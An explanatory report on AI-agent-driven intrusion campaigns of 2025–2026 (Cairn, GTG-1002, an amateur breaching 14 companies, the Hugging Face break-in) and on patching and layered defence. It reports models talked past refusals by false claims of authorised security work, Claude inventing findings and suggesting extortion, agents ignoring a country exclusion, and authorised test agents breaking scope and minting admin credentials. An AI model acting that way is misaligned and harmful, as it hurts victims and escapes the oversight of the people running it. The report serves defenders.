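*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a smaller campaign with more carefully chosen targets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations with the framework, Cairn, in August and September 2026. They attacked at least 19 organisations and gained access or obtained data at ten of them. The targets included seven organisations in the supply chain for computer chips and advanced manufacturing, three in defence and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the purpose was to gather intelligence for China.

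The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The operations then lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The researchers think that one person or a small team ran all the operations, targeting the 19 organisations within two weeks.

The agents' log recorded access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union. At an industry standards body, the attackers collected dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot. But the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, missing permission checks and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of systems they covered, but had not made the attacks more complex.

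This assessment seems less enthusiastic than Fagerland's, but the two are compatible. An agent can look clever by trying ordinary ideas on a system nobody else bothered to examine. An attack satisfies the inequality if it works often enough to justify its cost, whether or not it is clever.

The agents were also given information that someone had gathered beforehand. One task against a supplier of chip-making equipment included the addresses of the company's remote-access systems and shared passwords for several of its sites. The bill for using the model wouldn't include the cost of gathering this information.

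### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the case that made such attacks famous and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators entered a target, and a framework built around Claude Code divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. Claude kept detailed notes, so another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

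People approved the steps that made the attack more serious, which were moving from exploring a system to exploiting it, using stolen credentials to go further, and choosing which data to take. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In an example of stealing from a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

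Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported having credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking also raises c, because a person has to spend time on false successes as well as real ones.

### What 80 to 90% means

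Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the share left to people matters more for the economics. If people do 20% of the work an attack used to take, the same team can handle five times as many targets. At 10% it can handle ten times as many, and at 50% only twice as many. A fairly small error in the percentage would therefore change the estimated number of targets considerably.

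Anthropic doesn't define the unit behind its 80-90% figure, which could be commands, hours or something less exact. Its report says the company confirmed the figure by analysing the pace, number and pattern of requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while Anthropic's website applies it to the whole campaign. Choosing targets and building the framework would count as part of the campaign but perhaps not as tactical operations.

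In the two examples, people's share of the work was even smaller when measured by time. If the shorter approvals were for the shorter tasks, the operator supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time. One person could then supervise 19 to 31 attacks at once if the approvals were spread out and the findings needed no further checking. This is doubtful because some of the findings were false.

### The sceptics

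Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs before believing the account. He also asked why, 90% of the time, Claude would do what these attackers wanted when it gave ordinary users flattery, refusals and nonsense. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI speeds up attacks and probably lowers labour costs, but only for a tiny fraction of attackers. He argued that hype is good for business and that the case didn't meaningfully change the threat model.

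Tentler's request for evidence was reasonable. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other companies search their own logs for the group. It also said a government was behind the attack without explaining how it knew.

Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Admitting that spies used its model for weeks is embarrassing, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaign. But the story makes Claude look capable, and the report recommends that security teams try AI for defence. Anthropic therefore had more reason to exaggerate Claude's share of the work than to make up the attack.

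Later cases provide a partial answer to Tentler's question. In 2026, outsiders with no stake in Claude's reputation read the records of several attacks and found that agents had done most of the work. In the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 studied, the attackers used two Chinese model families, GLM and DeepSeek, and neither refused. These findings make Anthropic's account of what happened in 2025 much easier to believe, though they don't confirm it.

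Rudis was right that the techniques weren't new, and Unit 42 found the same a year later. His "tiny fraction" is less accurate now that people can run such attacks with a free program and a few thousand dollars. Even without new techniques, lower labour costs change the threat model of a small website, because the cost of the labour needed to attack it was a large part of its protection.

### An amateur and 14 companies

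In June 2026, the malware research group OALABS described an attacker with far fewer resources, a young man who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to access data from at least 14 companies. His prompts were full of typos and often as vague as "recon this". He used versions of Claude Opus, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) summarises the group's findings.

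The researchers had unusually good evidence because they had a copy of the man's whole working folder, which held over 1,000 sessions, including the prompts, the commands and the models' reasoning. Ahmed (2026) explains in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that the man kept his tools on a server he had broken into, probably to avoid being traced. The server's owner noticed, copied the folder and gave it to OALABS, whom he happened to know.

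The Claude agent had made up for his lack of hacking skill, but he had also asked it to edit his CV. The CV contained his full name and location, so anyone who read the logs could identify him.

Claude objected nine times and Codex once. The attacker got past these objections by claiming that he was doing authorised security work. Ten objections in 1,000 sessions is a rate of about 1%, but the rate for malicious requests was probably somewhat higher, because some of the sessions were harmless, like the one about his CV.

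Claude estimated how much money the attacker could make from the companies and suggested selling their data, extorting them or stealing from them directly. His attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. He could get into many systems but seems to have found it harder to make money from that access.

The case is good evidence that someone with little skill can break into companies. The attacker's mistakes show his inexperience more clearly than his short prompts do, since the people behind both Cairn campaigns also wrote very little. Experienced attackers may write short prompts because the agent doesn't need more.

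### Who does what

The attackers left different jobs to the AI, although people call all these attacks autonomous. We can compare them by who chose the targets, planned the steps, carried them out and checked the results. For comparison, the table's last row covers the intrusion at Hugging Face, which no person ordered.

| Case | Chose targets | Planned | Carried out | Checked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
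| 14 companies | A person | AI, prompted often | AI | Not clear |
| GTG-1002 | People | AI, with people approving the main stages | AI | AI, then people |
| Unit 42's Cairn case | People | AI | AI | AI, at least at first |
| 100 websites | Software, probably following a person's criteria | AI | AI | AI, at least at first |
| Hugging Face | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The amateur belongs near the top because he kept returning to the keyboard. He ran 1,000 sessions, or more than 70 for each company he breached, while Unit 42's case involved two or three Cairn operations for each organisation breached. Sessions and operations aren't equivalent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that he was much more involved. The entry for hackerbot-claw would depend on whether a person chose its targets, which investigators disagree about.

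AI carried out the attack in every case in the table, but the cases differ in whether people or software did the choosing and checking. Where people still do this work, their wages add to the cost of each attempt. The 100-website campaign could reach so many sites partly because software did the choosing.

Giving people fewer roles in an attack doesn't necessarily make it better. GTG-1002's operators checked Claude's claims before acting on them, whereas a Cairn agent can wrongly declare success. A state that wants one particular document may be willing to have people check the agent's claims, but a thief with 1,200 shops to try has less need for this.

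### How common such attacks are

Several of these attacks have now been reported. Besides the theft of the card records, Gambit Security reported in August 2026 that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. A public catalogue of malware research lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, compared with one under the company's report on GTG-1002.

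The number shows that Anthropic had many abusers to track, but not what share of attacks on websites involve an agent. It also doesn't establish a 37-fold increase, because the 2025 report was about a single campaign, "misuse" can include much besides break-ins, and a company finds more groups when it puts more effort into looking.

Website owners can't easily supply that share either, because a victim sees requests and stolen passwords but not the model behind them. Researchers could identify the AI in the Cairn cases because they had the attackers' records. Without such records, a victim would probably count the same break-in as an ordinary one.

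### Why published cases give no success rate

Published cases also overstate how often agents succeed, because security companies tend to write about the attacks that worked. Suppose 200 criminals use agents and 50 of them break into something. Security companies discover one in ten of each group, which gives them 15 failures and five successes, and they write only about the successes. Every attacker readers hear about got in, although only one in four actually did.

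Careless attackers are also much easier to study. OALABS got its logs because the amateur had left them on somebody else's server, and Fagerland found panels that had no password. Unit 42 learned how one attacker's system worked because the agent had accidentally put its own files online.

Cairn's open panels don't show everyone who uses it. The users on them all seemed to be after money. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity there, and assumed that states know how to secure their panels. Less than a month later, Unit 42 described a probable Chinese intelligence operation that used Cairn behind a login page.

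Leaving out failed campaigns makes agents look better than they are, but leaving out careful attackers may have the opposite effect, because people who protect their own systems are probably also better at attacking other people's. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Palo Alto Networks, NorForge and Anthropic, which published these reports, all sell something to people who worry about such attacks. They also have more reason to write about a campaign with famous victims than about one that failed. These incentives don't make the individual reports wrong, but they affect which attacks get reported.

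The ratios within a single campaign are more useful, because they at least count the failures. They range widely:

| Campaign | Targets | Breached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 websites | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | About 8% |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | "A handful" | Perhaps 15% |
| Unit 42's Cairn case | At least 19 | 10 | Up to 53% |

The last campaign didn't necessarily use better agents. Its operators had prepared some of the targets in advance and tried again with a stronger model when a weaker one failed. They also chose organisations for the information they held rather than how much they might pay, so each target was worth more effort. Unit 42 counted a target as breached if the attackers got either access or data, while the agents in the 100-website campaign pursued whatever goal the hacker had set.

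The owner of a particular website therefore can't use an 8% success rate to estimate how likely an attack on it is to succeed. The rate also isn't the yearly chance of a successful attack, because the same site may face no agents or several in a year. AI companies could measure attempts better than anyone else, since they can see failed attempts on their own services. But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and the attackers in Unit 42's case didn't use Claude.

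## Detection, patching and layered defence

Website owners can patch known flaws faster and detect intruders sooner, even though they can't control how many agents attack them. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so owners have to install it before attackers exploit that flaw. If an attacker gets in first, whoever reads the alerts has to stop them before they do damage.

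### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers are well ahead in the first race, although the published figures measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an overview of cases handled by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives an estimated mean time to exploit of −7 days for 2025. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average from the security company Rapid7 of three days for the third quarter of 2026.

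Patching takes much longer. The credit rating company Moody's found that flaws already under attack took a median of 87 days to patch, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026).

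| Figure | Published by | What it measures | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days (mean) | Mandiant | From the release of a patch to the first exploitation | 2025 |
| 3 days (mean) | Rapid7 | From public disclosure to exploitation | 43 serious flaws, July to September 2026 |
| 87 days (median) | Moody's, using Bitsight data | From disclosure to patching, for known exploited flaws | Two years of disclosures, up to February 2026 |
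| 43 days (median) | Verizon | Time to patch | 2025 |

A negative time to exploit means that attackers used a flaw before a fix existed. A few early attacks can make the mean negative. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws five days after the fix and a fifth, a zero-day, 55 days before it. The mean is (4 × 5 − 55) ÷ 5 = −7 days, even though owners had five days to patch in four of the five cases. Kutscher may be right that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, but a negative mean isn't enough to establish it.

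Both exploitation figures also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports more than 10,000 new disclosures in each of July and August 2026, while Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the whole quarter. An owner who tried to patch every disclosed flaw within three days would waste nearly all of that effort. Owners could start with flaws that attackers can exploit without logging in or getting a user to do anything, which made up 34 of Rapid7's 43.

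The patching figures in Verizon's report draw on more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents them as a survival curve, which plots the share of vulnerable systems that remain unpatched over time. The median is the day when that share falls to half. The curve includes systems that nobody has fixed yet, which an average of completed repairs would leave out.

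Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also reports that the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. This is hard to reconcile with a 43-day median, but the two figures presumably count different things, such as single machines and whole organisations. Even so, if attacks start on day three and the patch arrives on day 43, the site is exposed for 40 days.

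### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in time to exploit happened before AI agents were competent at hacking. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That drop accounts for 64 days of the total 70-day fall.

Mandiant still blames most breaches on ordinary human and systemic failures, and doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. But Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest models, so neither report can show what has happened since.

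The evidence for 2026 is mixed but points to a larger role for AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 18 a month instead of 11. Google attributes the growth to fast attacks on published flaws rather than a surge in zero-days. Attackers would produce this pattern if they used AI models to read patches, but Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" they are doing so.

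Rapid7 is more sceptical. Only 8% of the threat reports it tracked involved AI in an operational role, and its head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, says company boards confuse a sharp rise in finding flaws with a sharp rise in exploiting them. The 8% figure is uncertain because victims seldom know whether an agent attacked them.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an operator who directed a few hundred agents at a print-management server on 31 August. The agents wrote exploits for two published flaws that were four days old and broke into the first victim within four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the agents did not follow an instruction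 to avoid 28 countries.

Ezra and Zhang were writing for a venture capital firm, but the count they cite comes from GreyNoise. A school that took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reported, would have been more than five weeks late.

Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public fix was available. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while a few trusted people prepare the fix, and they assume that a hint isn't enough for others to find it. One developer's experience doesn't show how often a hint is enough.

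AI has also probably produced at least one zero-day exploit. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google stopped criminals who had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale.

AI therefore probably explains part of the rise in quick attacks during 2026. It doesn't explain the earlier decline, or why owners take months to install a fix. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that organisations should now go beyond patching and assume that attackers will exploit their flaws (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). Owners who assume this need to be good at detecting intruders.

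### How Hugging Face noticed

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents much sooner, on the third day after they got into its servers, but the agents had gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the break-in by correlating several signals, with help from an LLM. The company uses the LLM to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, the running record of what its machines and accounts are doing. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes that the early probes had each been too weak to escalate.

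Correlating odd events can reduce false alarms. Suppose five kinds of odd event each occur by chance on one day in ten. An alert for each of them would soon exhaust the staff, but if they are independent, all five will occur by chance on the same day only once in 100,000 days. In practice they aren't fully independent, because a faulty software update could set off all five at once, so a person or a model still has to judge what caused the cluster.

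The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face switched to round-the-clock paging afterwards, which suggests that serious alerts could wait longer for a response in July. A small site can probably adopt this kind of paging more easily than the LLM triage, provided that someone is willing to be on call at night.

Agents leave some unusual traces. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel activity, repeated actions, invented details in the logs and routes that a human attacker wouldn't take. Rapid7 suggests watching for jobs that read data they don't need. For example, a program that converts datasets shouldn't be looking for cloud passwords. This sign doesn't depend on whether the intruder is a person or an agent, so it should remain useful as agents change.

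Decoys can give an even clearer signal. SANS Institute recommends planting fake credentials, accounts and package registries, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. No legitimate user needs a fake password, so any attempt to use one is suspicious, and the alert avoids the false alarms common with firewalls. On 10 July an agent tested the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens it had found. A fake among them could have alerted the company a day before the break-in. Decoys also work against other attackers. Ezra and Zhang report that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a language behind most websites, four days before the flaws were publicly disclosed.

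Owners also need to keep their logs for longer. Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days isn't enough for long intrusions. It may also be too short when an AI company reports a break-in by its agent months later, as in the Medicare case, because the victim may have already deleted the logs it needs to check.

### When the defender's model refuses

Hugging Face then used its own LLM agents to work out from the recovered log what the attacking agents had done. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

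Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the real attack commands and malicious files that investigators have to submit, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face.

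Sophos calls the outcome ironic, because people had expected attackers to use open models and defenders to use closed ones. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the test should use real malicious material, since a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to process an actual log.

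That advice is easier to follow for a company with its own computing power. Following it also depends on open models staying legal. In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on them, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. A ban would have taken away the model used for that work.

### Looser access for verified defenders

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The intruder faced no such filters, so the refusals slowed only the victim, which needed to respond quickly. One proposal is to relax the filters only for people whose identity and job the provider has checked. A provider that had already checked Hugging Face's security team could have let it submit the log.

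The main argument against this is that attackers already pose as defenders, as the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 and the amateur who broke into 14 companies both did. Identity checks would stop someone who only claims to be a defender in a prompt, but not someone who has stolen a verified defender's account, and intruders are good at stealing credentials. Defensive work is also hard to separate from offensive work, because explaining why an exploit in a log failed also shows the reader how to make it work.

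Poireault cites an estimate by the UK's AISI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. On that estimate, a filter on a new model delays a determined attacker by perhaps half a year, until open-weight models catch up. That delay is still useful, particularly for the strongest models, if filters hold up as well against determined attackers as OpenAI's did against ExploitGym's ordinary prompts.

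Looser access therefore seems well justified for reading and explaining past attacks, since the attacker already has the material. The case is weaker for writing new exploits, because a defender may want one to test a patch, but a thief with the same access would gain much more.

The laboratories already make some exceptions, such as the programmes for approved researchers that the ExploitGym team used. Google takes another approach with AI Threat Defense, which uses its Gemini models for defence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents it as a response to the shift towards autonomous attacks. Both kinds of help are most useful to companies that arrange them beforehand, since a victim is unlikely to get through an approval process outside working hours.

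### The arithmetic of layers

If detection takes hours and patching takes weeks, the remaining controls have to slow the attacker down. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a control. A person who gives up after 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of success, while an agent that makes 500 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

Suppose there are three such controls and they fail independently. If one attempt has to pass all three at once, its chance of success is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so an attacker needs a million attempts on average. But if the attacker can pass one control and keep that access while working on the next, each control takes about 100 attempts and all three take about 300.

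Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because defenders sometimes send the attacker back to the start. A credential expires, for example, or the owner replaces a server with a clean copy. The table assumes that this happens after a fixed number of attempts:

| How long the attacker keeps progress (invented figures) | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 300 |
| Until a reset every 50 attempts | About 3,600 |
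| Until a reset every 10 attempts | About 88,000 |
| Not at all, since one attempt must pass all three | 1,000,000 |

With a reset every 50 attempts, the attacker has only a 1.4% chance of passing all three controls before being thrown out, and so needs about 72 rounds, even though the controls are no stronger than before. For comparison, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, which would be more than enough for the first two rows but far too few for the third.

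Short-lived credentials, isolation and rebuilding matter against a patient attacker because they take away what the attacker has already gained. Rapid7 recommends giving servers that process strangers' files few permissions and no broad access to cloud credentials, so that an intruder on one of them can't easily get any further. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the response that worked at Hugging Face combined mass replacement of credentials with "immutable" infrastructure, meaning machines that staff replace instead of repairing.

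### When layers fail together

The figure of a million attempts assumes that the controls are independent. If the attacker also has a one in 1,000 chance per attempt of finding a key that opens all three, the average falls to about 1,000 attempts, and adding a fourth control that accepts the same key would leave it at about that level. noze reports that Hugging Face had a shared credential with full administrator rights over a cluster, which is this kind of key.

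Resets can also leave attackers with some of what they have gained. OpenAI's agents kept credentials and attack code in an outside account, and shared discoveries on their message board. An attacker who knows the flaw that exposed a password can use that flaw again after the password is replaced, so the owner has to fix the flaw as well.

OpenAI had a worse version of this problem on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the company's package service, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Making credentials expire sooner wouldn't have helped, because the agents could issue new ones.

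### OpenAI's lessons and the SANS view

OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation, so that agents must get past all of them "simultaneously". But the same report warns that agents "build on one another's progress", and agents that can do this can get past the controls one at a time. The controls therefore work much better when combined with resets that undo this progress.

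It also recommends that organisations use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously. Production systems change every day, and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a security gap. The agents would keep trying to break rules that should always hold, such as a rule that no file-processing server can read the company's passwords. This would find a gap sooner than a yearly security test. The risk is that the agents attack systems outside the test, and OpenAI's intrusion began as an authorised test. Sophos points out that permission to attack one system doesn't confine a model to it, and that an agent may attack a company's suppliers.

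The SANS Internet Storm Center takes a calmer view of the July attack. It argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but that it relied on exposed credentials and unpatched flaws, which are familiar to any defender. It also advised treating OpenAI's first disclosure partly as marketing until someone corroborated it. Outside researchers have since studied the agents' records, so there is now much less reason for that doubt. Its reassurance that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks is also out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym two months later.

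Agents don't change the basic rules of intrusion, and OpenAI agrees. Sophos says the fundamentals of security still decide the outcome, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance says basic hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents. Both views are partly right. The useful measures are old ones, but a weakness that a person would find once in 100 attempts is much more dangerous when each attempt takes almost no effort.

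### Official guidance

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is some of the most practical official guidance for site owners because it identifies the flaws to fix first. A 2021 CISA directive gave US federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly listed flaws. The directive doesn't bind private companies, and the medians of 43 and 87 days suggest that few of them follow such a deadline.

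A flaw qualifies for the list only after somebody has exploited it, so there is always a delay. This mattered less when mass attacks came weeks after the first exploitation. In the print-server campaign, a school that waited for evidence of exploitation before patching might already have been attacked.

Sorting through flaws is also getting harder as their number grows. Greig reports that CISA counted more than 67,000 newly published vulnerabilities by September 2026, and that experts project 96,000 for the year. The US vulnerability database run by NIST received 263% more submissions in 2025 than in 2020, so most of that growth came before the current wave of AI discoveries.

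Mandiant's more demanding advice is that security teams treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. AI may not have caused that fall, since the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance. Teams can realistically treat minor alerts as urgent only if something sorts them first, and for most organisations that means the kind of LLM triage that Hugging Face uses.

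### Who gains from AI flaw-finding

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and there is good evidence that they are finding many more. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Microsoft released a record number of security updates three months in a row, and Moody's links the wider surge to AI. Google also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

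Finding a flaw helps only when the fix reaches the people who need it. In early 2026 an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. The discovery made owners who patched immediately safer, but those who took the usual weeks may have been worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, at least until an attacker would have found it independently.

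Defenders with early access to the best models could have a head start of about four months (122 days), the lower end of AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. If it takes 87 days for half of all sites to patch, defenders have only about 35 days to find a flaw and publish a fix for that half to be protected before attackers with open models could find it too. The other half would still be vulnerable. Publishing the fix also gives attackers a good description of the flaw, so in practice the head start may end that day.

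The advantage therefore depends on who installs the fix. A company that runs its own service, such as GitHub, can find a flaw, repair it and protect every user before telling anyone. If thousands of schools run a company's software on their own servers, the company has to announce the fix and wait for each school to install it.
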